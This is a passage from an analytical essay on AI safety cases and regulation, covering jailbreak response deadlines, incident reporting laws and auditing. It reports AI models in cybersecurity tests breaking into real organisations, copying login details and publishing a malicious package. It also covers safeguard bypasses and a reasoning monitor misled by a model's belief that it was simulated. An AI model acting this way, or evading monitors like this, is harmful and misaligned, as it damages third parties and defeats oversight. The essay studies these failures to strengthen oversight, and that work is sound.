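5. People decide whether to find new evidence, rewrite the claim, or change or restrict the model.

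Suppose a developer claims that its model can't break into a well-defended network without an expert's help. The indicator could be the model's success rate on 50 practice networks, with a limit of 10%. If a new tool raises the rate to 16%, the software flags the claim. The developer then has to argue that safeguards will stop the model from doing harm, instead of arguing that the model is unable to do it, and this takes different evidence.

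An inspector can check this claim by looking up when the rate passed 10% and what the developer did next. That makes it better than an ordinary process claim, such as a promise to review the safety case "as needed", which nobody could disprove. If the developer also promises to finish the revision or withdraw the tool within seven days, it has made a response claim.

However, a dynamic safety case monitors only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. A danger nobody thought of has no indicator, so it can grow while every reading stays normal. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the initial argument still has to be right, above all for severe risks. This limit may matter less often than one would expect. In two serious failures that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed in 2026, the assumption was obvious, but nobody was measuring whether it held.

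### An example safety case for misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical developer a deadline. Without safeguards, the developer's AI assistant could help a beginner cause large-scale harm. A beginner here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The safety case's top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the risk of such harm above a threshold T.

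The developer first hires a red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, and records how long they need to get a set of harmful requests answered. It feeds those times into an "uplift model", which estimates the expected harm in a year:

**risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

Here, a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The uplift is the risk with the assistant minus the risk without it.

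Safeguards reduce the risk by making each attempt take longer. If a beginner uses Q answers a day, r answers take r/Q days. Getting past the safeguards adds E(r) days, so the beginner needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success. Suppose a beginner needs 100 answers and uses two a day. Without safeguards, the attempt takes 50 days. If each answer takes an extra day to extract, it takes 150. If 40% of beginners would keep going for 50 days but only 4% for 150, the safeguards stop nine in ten of those who would otherwise have finished.

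After release, the red team keeps looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. It also searches for them online and buys them on black markets, as an attacker might. When the forecast risk approaches T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is short enough by simulating the worst case, in which somebody finds a jailbreak that works on every request and the developer can't fix it. The risk took three months to pass T, because each attempt takes a long time. This gives an estimate of the time to harm, which the water company couldn't estimate for an unknown contaminant. It is much less certain than a calculation of decay heat, since it depends on experts' guesses about how attackers behave, and Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a "toy model".

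The month begins when the developer identifies the rising risk, so the developer has at most two months to notice it. Noticing it in time depends on the red team finding the jailbreak nearly as soon as attackers do.

The claim that the developer will correct its deployment within a month is a response claim. The evidence offered for it is the developer's own policy of doing so, which shows what the developer intends but not how fast its staff can work. Clymer and colleagues recommend drills in a footnote, and the results would be much better evidence. They also rely on expert judgement for the claim that the assistant can add to the risk in only one way.

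Their argument works only for slow threats. A month is useless if someone can do serious harm within days or with only a few answers. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

### What the developers promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, used to contain something close to a response claim. From October 2024 until February 2026, it required a set of protections called ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people make weapons such as biological ones. Under one requirement, rapid remediation, Anthropic had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough to keep them from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. This requirement expressed the timing condition but didn't set a limit in hours or days.

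The evidence mostly concerned what the developer could do in response. In a plan from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) said it would detect jailbreaks through monitoring and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report them, and then retrain its classifiers, the models that screen requests and answers. If a fix took too long, staff could change the model's instructions in the meantime. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it said such measures were in place, including a way to generate artificial variants of a jailbreak for training the classifiers. A regulator would also have needed to know how long each step took and how long an attacker would need. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has sections on rapid response and on how the company deals with jailbreaks that work on almost any request.

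Anthropic promises less in the current version, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company commits to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections, but adds that it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". Nobody could truthfully give such a guarantee, but Anthropic could still have promised to act within a set time after finding a jailbreak.

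Anthropic has also changed what it will do if its safeguards aren't ready in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. Whether or not that reasoning is sound, the change shows how little an outsider can rely on a promise that the developer can rewrite before having to keep it. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

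Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The second, *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August. Its section on misaligned models (models that act against their developer's intentions) looks much like a safety case, with eight numbered claims and many subclaims. One is that catastrophic harm from certain irreversible threats "is likely to be mitigated", and another is that "threat modeling is sufficient". The first claim is about an outcome but uses "likely" instead of a probability, so even a catastrophe wouldn't quite disprove it. The second claim holds only if nothing important is missing, as with any hazard log.

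Anthropic set a more testable goal for red-teaming. It wanted an internal method that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026, and met the goal in October, almost three months early. This capability claim, with a pass mark Anthropic set beforehand, supports an argument about detection, though the automated system and the bounty hunters could both miss the same jailbreak.

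Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether the safeguards on a highly capable model sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and the company's leaders make the decision. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Google DeepMind comes closest to the practice of older industries. Its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability, and provides for updating the case afterwards. A body within the company decides whether the case is good enough. The company's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse, one based on the model being incapable of the harm and the other on safeguards that control it. Neither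 necessarily includes a time limit for responding if the argument turns out to be wrong.

Sorted by kind, the main claims look like this:

| Kind | Claim | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Anthropic's August Risk Report: catastrophic harm from certain irreversible threats is likely to be mitigated | Not even a catastrophe, strictly, because of "likely" |
| Response | Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer: it will correct a deployment within one month of identifying the risk | A drill or real event that takes longer |
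| Capability | Anthropic's roadmap: internal red-teaming matches or beats the bug bounty | A bounty that turns up more serious jailbreaks than the internal method did |
| Process | Anthropic's current policy: it will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | A report that comes late |

The only response claim with a deadline in the table belongs to a developer that doesn't exist.

### Who reviews these claims

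Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. The policy requires an outside review only if the public version of the report leaves out too much for a reader to judge its conclusions and the report covers a model that can fully automate the work of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers or otherwise dramatically speed up AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, can also ask for an outside review. It had not asked for one of the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi.

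Anthropic also commissions a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its own procedures. The reviewer could find that every report came out on time without learning whether Anthropic could contain a new jailbreak.

Anthropic has allowed more review than its policy requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed one section of the February report. METR reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it saw five passages omitted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consultancy.

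This kind of access is well suited to checking claims about how a company will respond to problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Someone who tests only the finished model can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every use of it, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the argument, but the argument is sound.

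The first results show the difficulty. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, though METR was allowed to disclose that it had done so. Secrecy doesn't make a review worthless, since nuclear inspectors also see documents that the public can't. The bigger difference from nuclear inspection is that METR works under an agreement with the company it reviews and cannot stop a release.

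### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the most serious risks and to report serious incidents. They can demonstrate compliance by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A signatory writes a safety framework, monitors its models after release, and gives the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the developer must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Describing these conditions means writing down some of its own defeaters, and the developer could easily attach an indicator to each one.

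Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Developers that don't follow their framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise as little as they can. Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its scaling policy.

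New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, contains similar duties and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| | First report of an incident | Who receives it | Must a regulator approve the safety argument before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour case | No |
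| RAISE Act | 72 hours | New York State | No |

Whether a developer meets these deadlines shows little about how well it responds to incidents, because they run from when the developer learns of the incident or has reason to believe that one has occurred. A developer that takes six months to notice a break-in still meets the deadline if it reports the break-in the next day. None of the three sets a maximum time for detecting or containing an incident.

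Some serious events may not count as incidents under SB 53, because most of its definition requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. If a model broke into a company's database without hurting anyone, the break-in would probably not count, although a regulator would learn a lot from it about the developer's monitoring.

The European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal after release. That resembles California's power over driverless cars, except that the AI developer doesn't need a permit to release the model. The Commission would have to detect a problem, or hear of it, in time to use this power.

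In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes stricter laws that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development (Amodei, 2026). On the day the essay appeared, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause shows that a leading developer can hold models back, but it is weaker evidence that the developer could quickly withdraw a model already in use.

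### Break-ins that took months to notice

Anthropic's tests provide the best public record of how a frontier developer handles a surprise. In a common kind of cybersecurity test, the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because its testing partner had set up the computers incorrectly. Several models attacked real organisations.

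One model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public code library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its later assessment give enough dates to reconstruct the response:

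| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April | The earliest of three further incidents begins |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models escaped from a test and broke into another company |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing 141,006 test runs, and stops all its cybersecurity tests the same day |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
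| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the organisations affected |
| August | Anthropic discovers the January incident |

Once Anthropic looked, it took a day to stop the tests and another to find the three incidents. But it had taken at least 12 weeks to notice the earliest of them, and at least six months to notice the one from January. Detection accounted for almost all of the total time to detect, decide and act, so halving the time to decide would barely have shortened it.

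The runs that caused the harm each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the malicious package was online for about one hour. PyPI's own security systems removed it, so an outside defender that didn't know about the test contained part of the attack before a review that depended on another company's disclosure could begin. PyPI acted months before the review if the attack dates from the spring, or weeks before if it came later. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first hadn't noticed anything.

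The January incident took longest because Anthropic's first review missed it. In its September assessment, Anthropic explains that the review relied on an AI-driven search for the relevant test runs, which missed some that also had internet access. Staff found them only while gathering records for METR's planned independent investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The outside review therefore helped before METR had examined anything, because preparing for it led Anthropic to look again.

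A dynamic safety case could have caught the problem much sooner. The models' instructions included the assumption that the test computers had no internet access. An indicator that counted outside connections, with a limit of zero, would have exceeded that limit during the first faulty run.

### What Anthropic changed

Before the incidents, Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample of test records after the fact, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It now has a classifier that checks for models trying to escape from a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This could cut detection time from months to seconds for behaviour the classifier recognises.

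Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents. The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A second new set, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, the incident that worried Anthropic most. The model's reasoning repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to the same conclusion. Two monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning could fail together, so a safety case shouldn't count them as independent layers of protection.

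These tests also used attacks Anthropic already knew about, much as Waymo presumably tested its correction against familiar road closures. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not anticipate these incidents in its pre-release testing, which now covers them, and that other gaps probably remain.

Anthropic's partners must now tell the model in every prompt which systems it may attack. One experiment suggests that this may be weak protection in a long test. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 attack, which ran to almost 1,900 actions, and inserted a reminder of the limits. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came just before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

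Anthropic also corrected its own explanation of the incidents. In July, it thought they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. This correction is a good example of the potential to learn. It also shows why a regulator shouldn't treat the first account of an incident as final, even when the operator is open.

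There is also some evidence that Anthropic had reserves. In spring 2026, before it knew of the incidents, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and froze changes to its main training environments for roughly a month while staff repaired them. Few hospitals could reassign so many people. But spare engineers can't respond to a problem nobody has noticed, and Anthropic admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the break-ins happened.

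### Filters that were off for eleven months

The August Risk Report disclosed a second failure of detection, in the area that ASL-3 was meant to protect. Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but for eleven months they did not cover conversations with contractors, about 133 million in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, points out that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier and changed its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result.

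The danger was probably smaller than if the classifiers had been off for the public, because Anthropic presumably knew who its contractors were. Still, the gap undermines any argument from rapid response, because retraining a classifier quickly after a jailbreak doesn't help in conversations where the classifier isn't running. Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap, whereas the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case had at most two months to notice a failure of its safeguards.

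The share of conversations that pass through the classifier would again have been a simple indicator. An auditor could check it without knowing anything about biology or the next jailbreak. A developer making a response claim could start with this kind of coverage figure for each monitor the claim depends on.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Sometimes the developer detects a problem quickly, but there is a delay afterwards. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers and companies access to its models so they can find and fix flaws in important software before attackers exploit them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

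Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. By 2 November, the project had produced 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were in the ledger:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
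| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. Since Garrity's previous analysis in September, the ledger had gained 4,613 findings but only 15 fixes. At that rate, clearing the reported flaws would take more than 50 years. The real rate must be higher if maintainers fix flaws before Anthropic updates the ledger, but VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also found that the gap between discovery and repair was growing.

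The ledger leaves out the project's commercial side. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own software without any entry appearing there. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. A large company with paid engineers can evidently handle many more findings than a volunteer with a day job.

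Manual review at Anthropic was also a bottleneck. In October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything, and released a tool that lets maintainers scan their own software and sort the results. Both steps shorten Anthropic's part of the work by giving more of it to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports and examined 34. Nineteen weren't security flaws, and he confirmed six as low in severity.

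A response claim therefore has to include the people who carry out the last step, even if they work for someone else. Anthropic can promise how soon it will report a flaw, but only the software's maintainer can fix it. Finding flaws faster lengthens the maintainer's queue but doesn't make the software less vulnerable until the maintainer fixes them.

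## A frontier AI adaptation argument, built and tested

AI developers' promises about future misuse mostly lack deadlines, so the safety case below is invented, along with its time limits and its test results. Its top claim is:

> If someone finds a new way to misuse our model after release, and would need at least 30 days to cause severe harm with it, we will detect and close that route within 10 days, in 95% of cases.

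The time limit starts when someone outside the company first gets the route to work. The route counts as closed when it no longer works for anyone, because the developer has either fixed its safeguards or withdrawn the model. The developer allows six days for detection, one for the decision and three for the repair, which leaves 20 days to spare.

The 30 days have to be days of access to the model. If an attacker could collect every answer they needed in two days and do the other four weeks' work without the model, closing the route on day 10 wouldn't stop them. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from making more. The invented developer needs the same assumption, which might be false for an attacker who plans ahead.

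### Six days to detect

The developer screens conversations as they happen, searches its logs afterwards, pays outsiders to report jailbreaks and watches criminal forums. Real developers, including Anthropic, use similar channels. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety challenge.

These channels show that a developer is looking, but not how quickly it finds anything. The evidence for the six-day figure comes from blind exercises, in which an outside team uses a route the staff don't know about, from ordinary-looking accounts, and records how long the staff take to notice.

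An auditor can check the result against real cases. For each route the developer has discovered, the auditor searches the logs for its first use and compares that date with the date of the first alarm. A developer that counts only from the day somebody reported the jailbreak would look much faster than it was.

The strongest defeater is that the developer can't date routes it hasn't found, so its record omits them. Suppose it has discovered 19 routes, each within six days, and five more are still in use undetected. Its record shows 19 successes out of 19, but the true rate is 19 out of 24, or 79%. Exercises help because the outside team knows every route it uses, including those the staff miss, but it can only use routes it has thought of.

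### One day to decide

Once staff have found a route, someone has to judge how serious it is and decide what to do. The developer's evidence that it can do this is a rota of people who may restrict the model without asking anyone, a severity scale written beforehand, and timed drills.

Anthropic has drafted such a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, running from 0 to 4. It takes into account how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Staff may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

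The scale compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so the same behaviour scores lower once other models can match it. This makes sense for a developer asking what difference its own model makes, but a regulator concerned with total danger could see scores fall while the danger grew.

An auditor could check the one-day limit by sending in a convincing report at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing the response. The main defeater is that restricting the model in a drill costs the company little, whereas in a real case the duty manager may have to cut off paying customers because of a finding that colleagues dispute.

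*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one such dispute. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend both models. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It might have left Fable 5 running if the decision had been its alone.

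Anthropic has since promised to begin preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The promise would be stronger with a limit on how long confirmation may take.

### Three days to close

Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer adds newly found jailbreaks to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. Repairing Fable 5 took longer. The government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, and by then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique. Anthropic spent some of that time reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, so the 18 days don't measure repair time alone. Still, the case suggests that the hypothetical developer shouldn't count on a permanent fix in three days. Its claim depends on being able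 to withdraw the model if the fix isn't ready.

Auditors can check a fix by having outsiders attack it. OpenAI worked this way with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute looked for universal jailbreaks that would get past OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tried again.

The strongest defeater is that a fix may stop most attempts without stopping a persistent attacker. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If a route still worked on 1% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. For Fable 5 this may not matter, since Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The invented developer still has to define "closed" by what someone can achieve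 after many attempts.

Later updates can also undo a fix. The new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did, and Anthropic intends to refine it. Any developer in that position will be tempted to loosen the filter, so an auditor should retest the old routes after each update.

### How many exercises the claim needs

The most direct evidence for the top claim is a series of blind exercises, each starting with a working route and ending when the developer has closed it. By the usual formula, 59 exercises without a miss support a claim of 95% reliability with 95% confidence. With one miss, 93 exercises are needed. At one exercise a week, even 59 would take more than a year.

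Testing the parts separately may take less time, since a drill of the decision alone might take an hour, but it gives a weaker guarantee for the whole chain. If the developer shows only that each of the three parts meets its time limit 95% of the time, the misses might all fall on different occasions. Up to 15% of routes could then have a late step, so the developer can guarantee that the whole chain finishes on time for only 85% of routes.

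Confidence falls as well. Having 95% confidence in each of the three results guarantees only 85% confidence that all three are true. Restoring both figures to 95% by the same reasoning would take 244 exercises of each part without a miss, compared with 59 of the whole chain. The separate exercises are still worth running because they show which part is slow.

Every full exercise also needs a working route. If the outside team can easily find 59 of them, the safeguards are poor. If it can't, someone at the developer has to create them, for example by weakening a filter for a few chosen accounts. Those people can't take part in the response and have to keep the secret from colleagues they work with every day.

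### Changing one condition at a time

The claim holds only under certain conditions, and each row below changes one of them:

| Change | Detect in 6 days | Decide in 1 day | Close in 3 days | Top claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm arrives in 5 days | Holds, but too slow | Holds | Holds, but too slow | Doesn't apply |
| The weights are public | Fails for outside copies | Holds | Fails for outside copies | Fails |
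| The failure weakens the monitoring | Fails | Holds, but nothing prompts a decision | Holds, but nothing prompts a repair | Fails |
| A new model replaces the tested one | Needs new evidence | Holds while the same people are in charge | Needs new evidence, except for withdrawal | Lapses until retested |

If a route leads to harm in five days, the top claim remains true but offers no protection, because it covers only routes that need at least 30 days. Detection may take six days, so even an instant decision could come too late. The developer would need a different claim, such as that it can detect a route in two days and decide to withdraw the model and do so in one more, which would leave two days to spare. A permanent repair could follow.

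When harm comes quickly, banning an account can prevent further cyber intrusions but can't undo those that have already succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, and a handful of its intrusions succeeded.

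Publishing the weights weakens the claim more. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run a copy. The developer gets no logs from those copies, can't update their safeguards and can't withdraw them. The decision claim still holds, but the developer can decide little beyond whom to warn. Stolen weights have the same effect, so a developer that keeps its weights private also needs to argue that nobody can steal them.

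Clymer and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their safety case, but note that a developer might argue its model helps society withstand misuse, for example by letting people find and fix software flaws. That would be a different argument, and it would depend on software maintainers, who may already have more reports than they can handle, as Project Glasswing found.

Even a developer that keeps its weights private can cut off access only to its own models. When Anthropic tested the one exploit in the Amazon report, every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which come from other companies. Suspending Fable 5 didn't stop people from producing it with those models.

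The third change is the hardest to notice from inside the company. Suppose the developer's monitor is a version of the model it monitors, and a new kind of prompt gets a harmful request past both by presenting it as part of a game. The monitor raises no alert, so the people who would decide and repair have no reason to start. Burton and McDermid argue that a system that supervises another needs a fundamentally different model of the situation, so that it can detect what the other can't.

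A second monitor helps less if it tends to miss the same routes as the first. If two monitors each miss 5% of routes and their misses are independent, 0.25% of routes get past both. But if the second misses a fifth of the routes that the first misses, 1% get past both, four times as many.

Some detection would continue, because bounty hunters, other companies and victims don't depend on the developer's monitors. The developer could measure how long detection takes through these channels alone by running exercises in which the outside team uses a route known to fool the monitor. It could also send its own system a known harmful request every hour and raise an alarm if nothing blocks it. That would quickly reveal that someone had switched off a filter, but not that the filter misses kinds of requests nobody has thought of.

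When a new model replaces the tested one, much of the old evidence no longer applies. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, three Claude models reached real systems and responded differently to signs that the systems were real. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 concluded, despite these signs, that it was still in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. An auditor couldn't have predicted one model's behaviour from another's. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

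Suppose the invented developer releases a new model every three months and runs one exercise a week. Each model then gets 13 exercises, and 13 successes support a reliability of only 79% with 95% confidence. To complete 59 before the next release, the developer would have to run almost five a week. The new model may also help attackers more, so a route that used to take 30 days might take 12, and the claim would no longer cover it.

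Withdrawal carries over better than repair, especially if the developer keeps an older model ready. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8. If customers can fall back on an older model in the same way, the duty manager loses less by withdrawing the new one.

### Whether the claim would excuse thin hazard analysis

A developer might use a claim like this to avoid looking for hazards. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), in *Variability*, make this objection to resilience engineering in general. An operator that assumes its people will solve future problems can save money by skipping much of the analysis and the expensive measures that the analysis would have called for. It is later surprised by hazards that an analyst would have found.

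The top claim does not prevent this. Suppose one developer's thorough analysis before release leaves four routes a year for outsiders to find, and another's thin analysis leaves 40. If each developer closes 95% of them in time, the first has one late closure every five years and the second has two every year. The claim is equally true of both, although the second has ten times as many late closures. The second would also build up a record of successful responses much faster, because it would have more routes to close.

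Supporters of adaptation claims can reply that these claims should cover only failures that remain after a proper hazard analysis and that people can recover from. On this view, the developer gets no credit for being able to respond to a hazard that it listed, or that a competent analyst would have listed.

A regulator could enforce the first condition, at least roughly. After each real incident, it could give analysts the developer's documents from the time of release and ask them to list the hazards. The analysts shouldn't know what happened, because almost any incident looks foreseeable afterwards. If they list the hazard that occurred, the developer should have found it. Anthropic would probably fail this test for its break-ins, since a careful analyst would have asked who had checked that the test computers were offline. The regulator could also limit the number of new routes a year,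 so that a developer with 40 new routes couldn't rely on closing most of them quickly.

### How anyone could know that a failure is survivable

The second condition is harder to apply because it requires judging the consequences of a failure that nobody has described. Whether it is met also depends on who has to survive. Ale and colleagues observe that society is resilient to bridge collapses in the sense that it can rebuild the bridge, but the people on the bridge are not.

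An engineer can sometimes put an upper limit on harm without knowing what would cause it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. Engineers can establish this without listing the ways an accident might begin. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this much stronger than an argument that such an explosion is improbable.

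The invented developer's argument may be able to cover unknown jailbreaks in the way that the water company's storage tank covers unknown contaminants. A jailbreak removes safeguards but doesn't make the model more capable than it would be without them. Clymer and colleagues rely on this in their worst case, where the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. The developer could give skilled testers an unrestricted version of the model and measure how far they get towards a severe harm. If the best of them would need at least 30 days of access, an attacker using a jailbreak that nobody has thought of should need at least 30 days too.

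This is probably the best available answer, but it has gaps. The testers can measure only the kinds of harm they attempt, and they have to stop before causing any, so part of the 30 days is an estimate. A real attacker may have more skill or money than the testers. Clymer and colleagues consider only beginners, which excludes state-sponsored groups like the one Anthropic detected. An attacker might combine the model with a better tool that appears after the test, so the developer would have to repeat the test as tools improve.

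A developer can limit what a model can reach when it acts by itself. An agent that can spend at most $100 and works only on copies of files can't lose more than $100 or destroy the originals, whatever goes wrong. But someone has to check that the limits are really in place. Anthropic mistakenly thought its test models were cut off from the internet.

Releasing the model to a few people first gives only limited reassurance about severe misuse. Suppose one user in a million would attempt something severe. With 1,000 users, the chance that at least one of them would is 0.1%, and with a million users it is 63%. Limiting the number of users makes an attack less likely, but it doesn't limit the damage one attacker could do. A small release works better against faults that show up in ordinary use.

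If unrestricted testers could cause severe harm within a few days, or if nobody can put a limit on the harm, the developer can't claim that unlisted failures are survivable. Its safety case must then rely on prevention, and a regulator should give it no credit for a 10-day response.

### What a regulator could reasonably demand

A regulator that accepted the claim would first need access to the logs to establish when anyone first used a route. METR's agreement for investigating the break-ins is a voluntary precedent. It covers test records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. According to Anthropic, it initially runs for eight weeks. A regulator would need permanent access as a legal right, and should choose for itself which records to open, since Anthropic's own first search missed an incident. Most conversations belong to people who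 have done nothing wrong, so inspectors could start with alarm records and exercise accounts, and open private conversations only to trace a known route.

A regulator could also require unannounced exercises. The regulator or its contractor would pick the dates and routes and keep the full count, so that the developer couldn't leave out failures. Some exercises should begin with the main monitor already fooled. Burton and McDermid similarly suggest that a regulator could require people who supervise automated systems to rehearse critical safety actions, since they may get little practice at stepping in.

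Authority to halt the model matters most when the developer and the regulator disagree about how serious a route is. The Fable 5 order shows that a government can halt a model, but the order was clumsy. It barred foreign nationals from using two models, and Anthropic had to suspend both for everyone because it couldn't check nationalities in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also says that the letter didn't give specific details of the government's concern. A regulator with powers like those of California's DMV could instead restrict one tool or one group of users, give its reasons, and state what evidence would end the restriction. It would still need the power to stop the whole model, because nobody can tell in advance which part the next route will use.

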